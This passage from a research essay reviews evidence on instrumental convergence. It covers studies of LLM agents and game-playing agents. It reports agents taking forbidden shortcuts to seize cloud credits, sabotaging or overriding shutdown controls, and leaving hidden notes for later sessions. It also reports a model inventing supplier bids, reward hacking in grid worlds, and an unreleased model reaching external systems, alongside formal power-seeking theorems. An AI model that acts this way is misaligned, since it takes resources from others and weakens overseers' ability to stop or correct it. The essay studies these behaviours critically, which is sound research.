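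The researchers also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The later model in each pair gamed its tasks more often, by between 32 and 170 per cent. The average increase was 301 per cent in the coding settings and 43 per cent in the others, and this kind of training uses many coding problems. The models may have learned particular tricks from flawed tests during training, or they may have learned to reason in a way that makes such tricks easier to find. The researchers could not distinguish between these explanations because they had no access to the companies' training records.

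### How often models take a forbidden shortcut

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tests more directly whether agents acquire resources or avoid shutdown, behaviours that have little to do with inventing a summary. It uses seven office-like tasks on a simulated computer, each with an official procedure and a shortcut.

In three of the tasks, the agent can use the shortcut to gain resources. It can take cloud credits from another team without approval, submit a computing job under an account with higher priority, or draw on a restricted reserve to make an audit pass. In two others, it can interfere with shutdown controls, either to save a training run or to keep its virtual machine usable. The last two shortcuts are overriding a maintenance stop and leaving hidden notes for future sessions. The prompt states the task but does not suggest the shortcut,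 which the agent has to find among the files and tools.

Ten models did each task three times under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. They took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. A program usually determined whether a model had taken the shortcut by checking the state of the simulated computer, so the result did not depend on the reasons the model gave.

| Condition | Shortcut | Official procedure | Shortcuts in 210 runs |
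|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Forbidden | Works | 4 |
| With monitoring | Forbidden | Works | 6 |
| Vague policy | Unclear | Works | 14 |
| Critical stakes | Forbidden | Works | 4 |
| Critical stakes and existential framing | Forbidden | Works | 3 |
| Shortcut allowed and useful | Allowed | Works | 17 |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | Allowed | Works | 1 |
| Official procedure blocked | Forbidden | Cannot finish the task | 37 |

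Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report the baseline and blocked counts and most of the differences between conditions. The other counts can be calculated from these figures and the total.

Blocking the official procedure had by far the largest effect on how often models took the shortcut. Even then, they usually did not take it, and they could still report the problem and stop. In one run of the cloud-credit task, GPT-5.5 reported that it was 500 credits short and left the task unfinished. In the same situation, GLM-5.1 transferred 500 credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later. Telling models that success was critical did not change how often they took the shortcut.

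The two conditions in which the policy allowed the shortcut are the closest match to changing the reward in a game. Models took the shortcut 17 times when it helped with the task and once when it did not, which is good evidence that they took it partly because it was useful. These 18 of the 86 cases broke no rule, so the overall rate does not measure disobedience.

The behaviour was concentrated in a few models and tasks. According to the explainer page for *Instrumental Choices*, Gemini 3 Flash took the shortcut in 17.3 per cent of its runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7 per cent and Kimi K2.6 in 6.5 per cent. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took it. Three tasks (the cloud credits, the maintenance stop and the expiring virtual machine) accounted for 73 of the 86 cases. An overall rate for language models would therefore depend heavily on which models and tasks the researchers chose.

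The run records suggest that most shortcuts were improvised. A review done largely by other language models confirmed a shortcut aimed at the task in 83 of the 86 cases. In 74 of those, the agent had tried the official procedure first, and in 69 it had opened a document describing the policy or its limits. In two of the three unconfirmed cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had followed the official procedure and the scoring program had apparently misclassified a harmless command. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning against the user.

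In a follow-up with the two Gemini models on the three worst tasks, simple changes made the models take the shortcut less often. With the official procedure blocked, they took it in 13 of 18 runs. This fell to 4 of 18 when the researchers reminded the models to report obstacles, stated the specific rule in the prompt, or supplied a tool for reporting that the task was blocked.

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested seven models on maintaining a Linux computer and also found low rates of actions that gained access, resources or protection beyond what the job needed. Across 2,800 tasks, a language-model judge flagged 51 cases, and human reviewers agreed with 40. Corrected rates ranged from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of Gemini's cases looked more like confusion, because it started on later tasks in the queue before anyone had assigned them.

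In half of the runs, Azarm and colleagues warned the models that they would be terminated if they passed fewer than 70 per cent of the tests. The threat did not raise the average rate, but it led Claude Opus 4.6 to go back and repair failed tasks more often. The model sometimes wrote that it wanted to get above 70 per cent. This was a kind of self-preservation, but the model acted openly and did more of its assigned work.

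### Competing for money

Most of these tasks have no opponent, but Vending-Bench, a test by Andon Labs, is closer to the competitive games. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes a version in which models ran competing vending machines for a simulated year and were told to make more money than the others. Claude Opus 5 invented supplier bids and broke agreements with rivals. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that another competitor, GPT-5.6 Sol, proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

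The clearest parallel to resource denial comes from an earlier model, Claude Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the model planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer, in "a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". This resembles the hiders locking away the seekers' ramps, except that the supplier also profits from the sales. The plan was instrumental because the instruction did not mention supply chains. The model could have learned this well-known business tactic from books and articles.

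Outside such simulations, agents have also left a test environment. OpenAI says it paused research runs that could execute code or reach the internet after a real incident. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports the company's statement that an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal testing.

### Ambiguous instructions or imitation

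A model that does something unwanted may have misunderstood what its user wanted. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2025) examines whether this happened in a test by Palisade Research, the group behind the chess study. Palisade had given models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next one would shut down their computer, and some models sabotaged the shutdown.

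Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro and counted the model as compliant only if it immediately asked for the next problem. It complied in 7 per cent of runs, and in 84 per cent when they told it in advance to allow a shutdown. In the remaining runs, its written reasoning showed that it was still trying to finish the maths or save its work. When they then stated that allowing the shutdown took priority over every other instruction, it complied in all of 1,000 runs. Compliance stayed at 100 per cent when they added that the model would be wiped and replaced.

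The same clarified instructions ended the resistance in o3 and o4-mini. All three models complied every time if the shutdown came after they had finished the maths. Palisade's own clearer prompts reduced resistance without eliminating it, and Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that they were also less effective than the clarified instructions in their version of the test. They concluded that the models were mainly trying to complete a task under conflicting instructions, though they did not rule out a mild preference for staying on.

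One reader objected in the comments that this explanation is compatible with an instrumental one. If a model avoids shutdown because it cannot finish the maths once it is off, then avoiding shutdown is instrumental, even if a clearer instruction can override it. The objection is sound, because the results with clarified prompts are evidence against a fixed drive to survive but don't show that the original resistance was unrelated to the task. However, they do show that a person can sometimes remove the behaviour with a sentence, without retraining the model.

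Ambiguity may also explain some refusals in the system-administration test. Azarm and colleagues sent models a security alert that told them to abandon their task and included a code mentioned in the original instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70 per cent of these alerts as attempts to trick it, because they arrived as ordinary user messages. The researchers could not send Claude a system message mid-conversation. Ignoring a genuine order to stop is dangerous, but suspicion of such messages also helps protect against impostors. Azarm and colleagues counted these refusals separately from power-seeking.

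Clearer instructions are not always enough. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) put language models into small grid worlds that other researchers had designed for reinforcement learning. In one, the agent should go round a track but can also collect points by stepping back and forth over a single arrow. GPT-5-mini ended up stepping back and forth. Çağatan and Zhao had not told it the purpose of the track, so they tested whether doing so would help another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct. Its score for real progress rose from −9 to 22, but a related reasoning model scored 48 without being told the purpose.

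Good behaviour can also result from a misunderstanding. In another grid, the reasoning model scored well for not resisting interruption, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile that switches it off for an object to collect and walked onto it.

The other explanation is that models imitate human writing, which contains many people who cheat when they are losing and fictional computers that refuse to be switched off. A model may continue such a story without working out that the action would help. Models rarely took the useless shortcut in *Instrumental Choices*, which counts against imitation as the whole explanation there, but a model could also have learned from human examples when a shortcut is worth taking. Models may also treat the situation as a test or a puzzle. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes raised the possibility that getting past the shutdown was the real challenge.

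These problems make it hard to compare language models with the hide-and-seek agents. If a language model overrides a control, the cause may be human examples, habits from earlier reinforcement learning, the wording of its prompt or its reasoning about the task. The hide-and-seek agents learned only from their reward. Most language models also did not learn their behaviour through self-play, so their shortcuts are weak evidence of what self-play produces.

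### Training language models by self-play

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used self-play to test whether playing simple games would improve language models' reasoning outside the games. The models played three zero-sum games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a three-card version of poker) and a negotiation game. They were rewarded only at the end of each game. One model played both sides, writing out its reasoning before every move.

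Playing both sides creates a difficulty, because one side may have an advantage. In tic-tac-toe, for example, the first player wins more often. Liu and colleagues therefore kept a running average b of past results for each side of each game, and trained the model on

A = R − b

where R is the result of the latest game. If the first player has averaged 0.4, a win counts as 0.6 and a loss as −1.4. Without this correction, the models gradually stopped writing out their reasoning, and their performance on other problems fell.

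Liu and colleagues then tested the models on eight sets of problems, mostly in mathematics and science, that were not part of the game training. For comparison, they trained other copies to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model.

| Model | Average score before | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
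| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play gave the best average for every model, but the large gains, of 8 to 10.5 points, were all in base models, which have had little or no training in following instructions. The other two models gained 2.0 and 1.4 points. Some of the improvement in base models may come from learning to set out an argument and finish with a usable answer. However, imitating games could also teach that, and it helped less.

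A changing opponent seems to have mattered. A model trained against a fixed opponent went from winning none of its games to winning 62.5 per cent, but improved less on the other problems than the model trained through self-play. The self-play model kept winning about half its games against a slightly older version of itself, so the games stayed challenging.

Liu and colleagues also used another language model to look for similar reasoning habits in the games and the maths solutions. Late in training, case-by-case reasoning appeared in 72 per cent of the games and 71 per cent of the solutions. Expected-value calculations appeared in 78 per cent of the games but only 28 per cent of the solutions, which makes sense because fewer maths problems call for them.

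Writing out cases earned no reward in the games, so it was instrumental in the same sense as building a fort. But it remained useful after the game was over, while a fort is useful only where there are boxes and seekers. These models, however, could already read, write and do some mathematics before their first game. Liu and colleagues tested only reasoning and play in other games, and did not check whether self-play had made the models more likely to hoard resources, obstruct others or tamper with a task.

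## Whether the strategies show instrumental convergence

Writers on AI risk have proposed several intermediate goals that agents might converge on, whatever their final goals. The table compares five of these goals with what the agents did in the three games. "Learned unpaid" means agents learned the behaviour without human examples or a reward for the behaviour itself.

| Proposed goal | Hide-and-seek | StarCraft II (AlphaStar) | Dota 2 (OpenAI Five) |
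|---|---|---|---|
| Gaining resources | Learned unpaid: boxes for forts | Copied from people, then taken further: extra workers | Paid directly: gold and experience |
| Removing rivals' options | Learned unpaid: locked ramps and spare boxes | Probably copied from people: unpaid attacks on workers | Mostly paid directly: denied creeps, gold the enemy misses |
| Self-preservation | Impossible: nothing can destroy an agent | Paid directly: a player with no buildings loses | Paid directly: a hero loses a point for dying |
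| Goal preservation | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |
| Self-improvement | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

No agent had an action that could change its reward function or its own network, so the games can't show whether agents would protect their goals or improve themselves. StarCraft players can buy upgrades and Dota heroes gain levels, but these make the units stronger without changing the policy. The entries for self-preservation are also weaker evidence than they seem, because when a Dota hero dies, the network that controls it keeps running and the hero soon returns to the game.

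The main evidence is therefore the use of boxes and ramps in hide-and-seek. A similar but smaller example is OpenAI's one-on-one Dota 2 agent, which cast its spells where the enemy could not see them.

### Counting the goals that favour an option

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) state the convergence thesis mathematically. They describe an environment as a set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another. A reward function assigns each state a number. They keep the environment fixed, vary the reward function, and ask how many reward functions make a given action best.

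Suppose an agent must choose between two options. Option A lets it settle permanently in any one of three rooms, while option B leads to a single room it can never leave. The agent knows how much it values each room, but we do not, so we treat the four values as independent draws from the same continuous distribution. Ties then have probability zero and each room is equally likely to be the best, so the best room is behind option A with probability 3/4.

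The agent in this example goes wherever its favourite room is and doesn't value freedom or choice. There are more rooms behind A than behind B. If the room behind B represents being switched off, staying on is best for three in four goals.

Turner and colleagues count the ways to rearrange a set of values, so they don't have to say how likely each goal is. For example, the values 1, 2, 5 and 9 can be assigned to the four rooms in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the 9 ends up behind A. Any other four different values give the same count. In the paper, "most" reward functions favour an action if at least as many rearrangements favour it as favour the alternative.

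Turner and colleagues proved that, in an environment with three states to stay in and one shutdown state, avoiding shutdown is best under at least half of the rearrangements. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) raised this lower bound to three-quarters, which matches the example. Both results apply to agents that maximize their average reward over an unlimited future.

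The 2019 paper also defines power, as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the largest total discounted reward an agent can collect starting from state s, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and the average is over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent cannot change where it already is. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If the values of the rooms are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and γ is very close to 1, the corridor behind A has a power of 0.75, which is the average of the largest of three draws. The room behind B has a power of 0.5.

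The best action can be one that brings less power, as an example from Turner and colleagues shows. A long road leads to three towns, and a short cut leads to only two of them. The long road gives a traveller more power, but two times in three the best town can be reached by the short cut, which is then the better route.

Turner and Tadepalli use Pac-Man as their example from an actual game. They keep the rules, replace the score with an arbitrary reward function, and show that under most such functions it is best not to die immediately. This is because Pac-Man can still reach thousands of situations while alive but only a single "game over" screen after dying. They suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million makes immediate death the best choice.

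The theorem fits hide-and-seek less well. An episode ends after 240 steps whatever the hiders do, so they have no shutdown to avoid. Locking a ramp does resemble power-seeking in the formal sense, because only the hiders' team can unlock it, so they can still use the ramp and the seekers cannot move it. But hiders also learned to push ramps through the wall of the arena, which put the ramps out of everyone's reach. Hiders who were keeping their options open would have preferred to lock the ramps. Their reward was the same either way, because both strategies kept the seekers from moving the ramp to the fort.

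### What a single goal can test

The convergence thesis is about the share of goals that favour a behaviour, so an agent trained on one goal is a single data point. Suppose we consider two hypotheses about the fork equally likely, one that three-quarters of goals favour A and the other that half do. If we train an agent on a randomly chosen goal and it takes A, the probability of the first hypothesis rises only from 50 to 60 per cent, because the result is 1.5 times as likely on that hypothesis. If ten agents with independently chosen goals all took A, the probability would rise to about 98 per cent.

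Baker and colleagues ran hide-and-seek from three different starting points, and Mei and colleagues reproduced the first four stages. These runs are good evidence that the hiders' reward reliably leads to locked ramps in that arena, but they aren't evidence about other rewards, because they all gave the hiders the same one. The researchers also chose the hiders' goal together with an arena full of building material, so it isn't a random sample of possible goals.

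The food games came closer to a test, but in all of them the hiders still had a reason to obstruct the seekers. A better test would keep the arena, the boxes and the timetable fixed and choose the rewards at random. One group of hiders might earn points for boxes in the northern half of the arena, another for standing close together, and another for spinning on the spot. The researchers could then count how many groups learned to lock the ramps.

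Hiders rewarded for spinning would probably not learn to lock boxes or ramps, since seekers cannot stop them from spinning. Hiders rewarded for keeping boxes in the north might well lock the boxes there so that seekers could not drag them away, but they would have little reason to lock ramps. OpenAI's standard set-up took 34 hours to reach ramp locking, so training hiders on a hundred different rewards, one after another, would take nearly five months.

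### Rivals whose goals are unrelated

The three games are zero-sum or close to it, so it is unsurprising that the agents learned to deny their opponents resources. The convergence thesis becomes more worrying if agents also obstruct others whose goals merely differ from their own.

Turner and colleagues modelled a single agent and wrote that they did not yet formally understand when seeking power means taking it from others. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives an example in which it does not. Friends are ordering a pizza, and each would accept any topping another suggested, so each has complete power over the order without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney thinks that once people want different things and will not give way, one person's power comes at least partly at the expense of others'.

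Harris's *Experiments in instrumental convergence* calculates how reinforcement learning agents with unrelated goals compete for options. The purpose of the series is to find out whether AI systems that learn faster than people would compete with people by default. It covers a single agent first, then several agents, and then larger worlds and physical interactions between the agents.

A simple calculation shows how unrelated goals could be enough. Suppose two agents share a world with four possible outcomes, and one of them chooses the outcome for both. Each outcome is worth between 0 and 1 to each agent, with all values equally likely. The table gives the first agent's average result.

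| The rival's goal | If the rival chooses | If the agent chooses | Gain from taking over the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Unrelated | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Directly opposed | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

A rival with an unrelated goal picks an outcome that is effectively random for the agent, worth 0.5 on average. An opposed rival picks the worst of the four outcomes. The agent therefore gains half as much from taking over the choice when the goals are unrelated as when they are opposed. This assumes that the agents share one outcome. If each agent could have its own, as when everyone orders a separate pizza, an unrelated rival would not make the agent worse off.

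Zero-sum rules therefore strengthen the incentive to take control, but that incentive can exist without them. In the apple-gathering experiments of Leibo, Perolat and colleagues, for example, agents learned to shoot rivals even though they received no direct reward for their rivals' losses. However, those agents were all rewarded for collecting the same apples, so the experiments do not test agents with goals as different as collecting apples and stacking boxes.

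### Useful resources and ordinary tactics

The argument for treating the games as evidence of instrumental convergence starts from Joseph Carlsmith's claim, quoted by Tarsney, that power is extremely useful for accomplishing objectives, almost by definition. In hide-and-seek, boxes and ramps are resources because what happens to them greatly affects the score. The agents learned to use them without being rewarded for touching them. Outside games, money, computing power and access to other machines similarly affect what an agent can achieve. If training can teach a hider to control boxes, a similar process might teach a more capable system to control these resources.

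This is a reasonable argument that the mechanism exists, but weaker evidence that it is general, because a more ordinary explanation predicts the same behaviour. Keeping useful tools away from opponents is a common defensive tactic. An agent that gets better at any competitive game will learn to use the objects in it, just as a chess program learns to use its rooks, and we don't treat skill with rooks as evidence that machines will seek power. To favour convergence over this explanation, we would need to see the same behaviour under goals that have little to do with winning a contest.

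Showing that something would be useful to an agent also doesn't show that the agent will pursue it. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that being a billionaire would help with many of a person's aims, but that most people sensibly do not try to become one because the attempt takes time and will probably fail. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that people have several goals at once. Thorstad would find money useful, but would not rob a bank even if certain to get away with it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too.

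Hide-and-seek removes almost all of these obstacles. Hiders have 96 steps in which nobody can interfere, locking a ramp takes them little time, and a locked ramp harms nothing they are rewarded for. This makes the game close to an ideal case for inferring that an agent will do something from the fact that it would help. An agent with several concerns, or one that has to take risks to gain control, might behave quite differently.

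Thorstad argues that the case for an AI catastrophe needs a much stronger claim, that many agents would seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity. An agent can want some resources without wanting that much power. The hiders' behaviour is modest by this standard, since they took control of a few boxes and ramps that they were allowed to use.

### What random goals favour

Gallow tests the convergence thesis by imagining a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. In a one-off choice between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. This holds even if one act is "acquire resources", since Sia's desires might count against having them.

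With three or more acts, a small bias appears. An act that is certain to bring about one outcome is worth whatever that outcome is worth, which may be a lot or very little. An act that might lead to any of several outcomes is worth their average, which is rarely extreme. The more certain act is therefore more often the best of the three, and more often the worst. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the outcomes, the spread in an act's value is proportional to

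√(p₁² + p₂² + …)

which is 1 for a certain outcome, about 0.71 for a coin toss and 0.5 for four equally likely outcomes. In Gallow's illustration, Sia chooses three acts with different spreads 38, 33 and 29 per cent of the time.

Gallow finds three biases: towards leaving less to chance, keeping one's present desires, and having more choices later. The argument does not yield a bias towards survival, resources or cognitive enhancement. An agent that makes itself more intelligent may even leave more to chance, because it cannot foresee what it will choose afterwards.

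The bias towards keeping one's desires is disputed. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that has dropped a goal no longer has it and so is not failing to pursue one of its own goals. The games cannot help settle this dispute, since no agent in them could change its own goal.

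Gallow's even odds differ from the three-in-four result at the fork partly because an agent at the fork gets to choose again after taking A, and Gallow agrees that later choices create a bias. They also differ because a room in the example is worth the same however the agent got there, while Gallow thinks that real agents may also care about the route. Sia, for instance, might want to calculate digits of pi and dislike spending time seizing resources. The more the route matters relative to the rooms, the closer the odds get to one in two.

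On this point, the games are more like the example than like Gallow's version. The hiders' reward depends on whether anyone can see them, not on how they hid, so they could not learn an aversion to locking a ramp. An AI system trained to respect other people's property might learn such an aversion.

Tarsney defends a limited form of the instrumental convergence thesis. One position gives an agent more power than another if it lets the agent bring about everything the other does, and more. An agent with random goals is more likely to choose the more powerful position. If that position lets it do better in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is practically certain to choose it and will accept some risk to get there. Gallow regards results like these as nearly true by definition. Tarsney replies that we can still learn something from them about what agents would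 give up for power.

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no ranking by power can predict the more likely choice in every case. Suppose an agent faces four possible outcomes. In one position, it can rule out one outcome of its choice, leaving the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of one outcome of its choice to a half, leaving a sixth for each of the rest.

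An agent that is happy with every outcome except one disaster should take the first position, where it can always avoid the disaster. In the second position, the disaster would still happen one time in six. An agent that wants only one of the outcomes should take the second position, where it succeeds half the time rather than a third of the time. We cannot say which position is more powerful without knowing something about the agent's goals.

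Tarsney thinks that instrumental convergence is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost any outcome serves almost any goal. It is less predictive in a world of many rivals, where seeking power is risky and takes resources. The preparation phase in hide-and-seek resembles the first situation on a small scale. StarCraft and Dota are more like the second, since both sides can act from the start and every attack uses resources. This may partly explain why control over objects shows up so clearly in hide-and-seek.

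### Whether counting goals predicts anything

Thorstad objects to the counting. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would produce a robber, but that doesn't mean this person could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible acts increases the number of rearrangements that favour a crime, without making a crime any more likely. Similarly, an agent's training may make some goals far more likely than others, however many rearrangements there are.

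The count also depends on how we divide the world into states. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can move around in but never leave. At the fork, we could replace the one room behind B with ten rooms in which the agent counts sheep. If we again treat all the values as independent, the best room is behind B 10 times out of 13, so most agents would choose B and count sheep forever.

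One could reply that ten nearly identical rooms should count as one because they should have nearly identical values. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply but points out that it abandons simple counting, since we would first have to know which differences an agent cares about, which depends on its goals. I think this objection succeeds against using the three-in-four figure as a forecast. It does not undermine the more modest point that agents often benefit from keeping useful options open.

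Turner and colleagues anticipated part of the criticism, noting that some rearrangements may be more likely than others in practice and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They worried that it may be hard to find reward functions that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Tarsney adds that precise odds matter little when the stakes are high, because a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough to worry about.

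Thorstad is more optimistic about systems built on language models, because they understand what people mean. When GPT-4o was asked to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, its answer ruled out giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. But a model's answer to a question is weak evidence of what it will do as an agent. In the office tasks of *Instrumental Choices*, some models used forbidden shortcuts to gain resources, although most runs involved no such shortcuts.

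### Best policies and trained ones

Turner and colleagues' theorems describe optimal policies, which earn the most reward possible in their environment. Trained policies often fall well short of this. With much smaller training batches, for example, the hiders never learned to defend against ramps. The game and the reward were the same, and therefore so was the optimal policy, so a theory of optimal policies cannot explain the difference in behavior. OpenAI Five fell short even more clearly by habitually avoiding Roshan, which meant passing up a large direct reward.

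Turner later criticized how people used the result. In a note added in May 2023 to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a post about the theorem, Turner called it correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". Turner also wrote that the post gives a badly unrealistic picture of what reward does. In the theorem, reward is what the agent is trying to get, whereas in training it is a signal that adjusts the policy, and the resulting policy may not be trying to get reward at all.

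Turner and Tadepalli tried to close this gap by extending the argument to decision-makers that are far from optimal, including ones that learn from experience. They require only that the decision-maker be "retargetable", meaning roughly that changing a setting, such as the reward, can redirect it to a different outcome. If three outcomes lie behind A and one behind B, and the settings can steer the decision-maker to any of them, most settings send it to A.

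This is more realistic, but it still assumes that training can teach the agent to reach the outcomes behind A. In hide-and-seek, some strategies took hundreds of millions of episodes to find, and training may have been unable to find others. Before applying the result to a trained agent, we would have to check what its training could have taught it.

On the original definition of power, anyone who can buy a lottery ticket has the power to win the lottery, because some choice of ticket wins. Turner and colleagues' 2019 paper therefore suggests a second definition that accounts for an agent's limits by measuring power by the policies the agent knows how to find. On that definition, a ramp gave the seekers almost no power until they learned to climb it, so the hiders had almost none to take away before then.

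### Subgoals or habits

A hider that locks a ramp would look the same on video whether it had a subgoal or a habit. If it had a subgoal, something inside its network would represent the ramp being out of use and guide its actions towards that result. A habit would be a response to certain observations that training strengthened because it tended to lead to reward.

One way to tell whether a hider aims to put the ramps out of use or has a rigid habit of locking them is to disable the ramps by other means and see whether it still goes to them. For example, a game could start with every ramp in a cage, provided the hiders had never seen a cage before. A hider with the aim should go straight to building its fort, while one with the habit might still go over to the ramps. Starting with the ramps already locked would be a weaker test, because during training hiders often saw ramps that a teammate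 had just locked, and they could have learned a separate habit for that situation.

Hiders that could not lock ramps learned to pull them into their room instead. But the two methods came from different policies trained in separate runs, so they do not show that any one hider could switch methods to reach the same result.

Researchers have found stronger evidence of internal plans in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The networks learned to play through reinforcement learning, without a built-in planning procedure.

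*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) describes probes, small models trained to read information from a network's internal activity. One probe predicted the direction in which the network would later push a box from each square. When the researchers altered the internal activity to change the probe's prediction, the network's later pushes changed too. The researchers who predicted OpenAI Five's attacks did not alter its internal activity in this way.

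The Sokoban network also revised its plans. In one level, it planned to move a box down and to the right but later did something else. The researchers found no sign that it held several plans at once or compared their values. They think there is strong evidence that the network had a plan, but very limited evidence that it searched among plans.

The agents' planning generalizes beyond the levels they trained on. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that agents trained on levels with four boxes still formed plans linking boxes to targets when there were five or six. They also formed plans in levels from which the researchers had removed the player.

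*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) looks at how such a network stores and builds its plan. Many of the network's channels, which are layers of activity laid out like a map of the level, directly represent a tendency to move in a particular direction, either soon or later. The network's solve rate rose by 4.7 per cent when researchers gave it extra time to compute by showing it the first position ten times before letting it move.

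Reinforcement learning on Sokoban can produce a network that represents where a box should go and acts on that representation. Most pushes in Sokoban only prepare for later ones, so these plans are instrumental in a modest sense. We can't assume the hide-and-seek agents work the same way. Sokoban severely punishes a lack of foresight, while hiders can unlock a misplaced box and try again, so their training may have put less pressure on them to plan.

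Researchers could use the same methods on the hiders by training a probe to predict where a ramp will end up, altering the activity the probe reads, and checking whether the hider takes the ramp somewhere else. If the same representation guided dragging, locking and pushing, that would be good evidence of a subgoal. Repeating the test on hiders from the food games would show whether agents trained on different rewards had formed the same subgoal.

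## Why the strategies stayed inside the games

The hiders took control of ramps and spare boxes, but their actions changed nothing beyond the simulated arena. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five stayed within their games too. At least five things could explain this: the commands the agents could issue, what they could observe, how training assigned credit, the engineers' corrections, and the difficulty of reusing the agents' skills elsewhere. Several of these applied to every project, so we have to judge how much each one mattered by asking what would happen without it.

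### Commands that only the game could carry out

A policy chooses an action from a list, and another program carries it out in the game. OpenAI Five chose among 8,000 to 80,000 actions at a typical step, depending on the hero. AlphaStar had far more options, but its commands passed through a layer that allowed at most 22 different actions in five seconds. Having more options did not let a policy act outside the game, because every option was a game command and none opened a file or sent a message.

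The hide-and-seek agents used some strategies that OpenAI says it did not know the environment supported. The agents were therefore limited by what their commands could do in the simulator rather than by what its designers had planned. In principle, a bug could let a series of legal moves overwrite part of the computer's memory, and training would reinforce those moves if they raised the reward. The bugs that the hiders and seekers found affected only simulated objects.

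If the hiders had been given an extra command that set their score to the maximum, random play would have triggered it almost immediately, and training would soon have made it a habit. Access to a general-purpose computer terminal would probably have made much less difference. If a useful command has 20 characters and the keyboard has 50 keys, random typing produces it about once in 10³⁴ attempts, while the whole hide-and-seek progression took less than a billion games. Access was enough for the language models in the chess study because they already knew how to write commands.

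### Observations that described only the game

The hide-and-seek agents observed objects, other agents and the time left to prepare. OpenAI Five received about 16,000 numbers describing the match, and AlphaStar received a list of visible units and an overview map. None of these inputs described the computers, the engineers or the training schedule. In August 2018, the Dota team removed some inputs that Berner and colleagues call "cheating" observations. These were presumably also facts about the match, but ones that human players could not see.

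An agent cannot adapt to something it has no information about. For example, a hider could not behave differently the day before the engineers saved a copy of its policy, because nothing in its input depended on the date.

But an agent can learn to benefit from effects it cannot see, because training does not require it to observe why an action leads to reward. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested agents that observe nothing, and some of them still learned to give up reward now for more reward later. A capable agent might also infer what it cannot observe. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would work out that an outside world exists.

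Extra observations alone would probably have changed little. If the hiders had seen the engineers' calendar, they could not have acted on it by moving boxes. Observations matter more once an agent has commands that affect things outside the game, because it then needs feedback to use them well. The chess-playing models had this feedback, since they could read the results of each command before writing the next one.

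### Credit that stopped at the end of the game

Training optimizes a discounted sum of rewards that ends with the last step of a game and starts again in the next. Baker and colleagues also set the critic's forecast to zero at the end of each episode, so the forecast doesn't include rewards from later games either. If a hider gave up five points to make the next game easier, the current game's total would fall by about five points, and the benefit would count toward a different total. Training would normally make the act less likely, however useful it was in the long run.

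The three projects differed in how far ahead rewards counted within a game:

| Agents | Length of a game | Weight of later rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Hide-and-seek | 240 steps | At the first step, a reward at the last step counts for 62 per cent |
| AlphaStar | About 10 minutes | No discount, so the result counts in full from the start |
| OpenAI Five | About 45 minutes | With the longest setting, a reward 14 minutes away counts for about 37 per cent |

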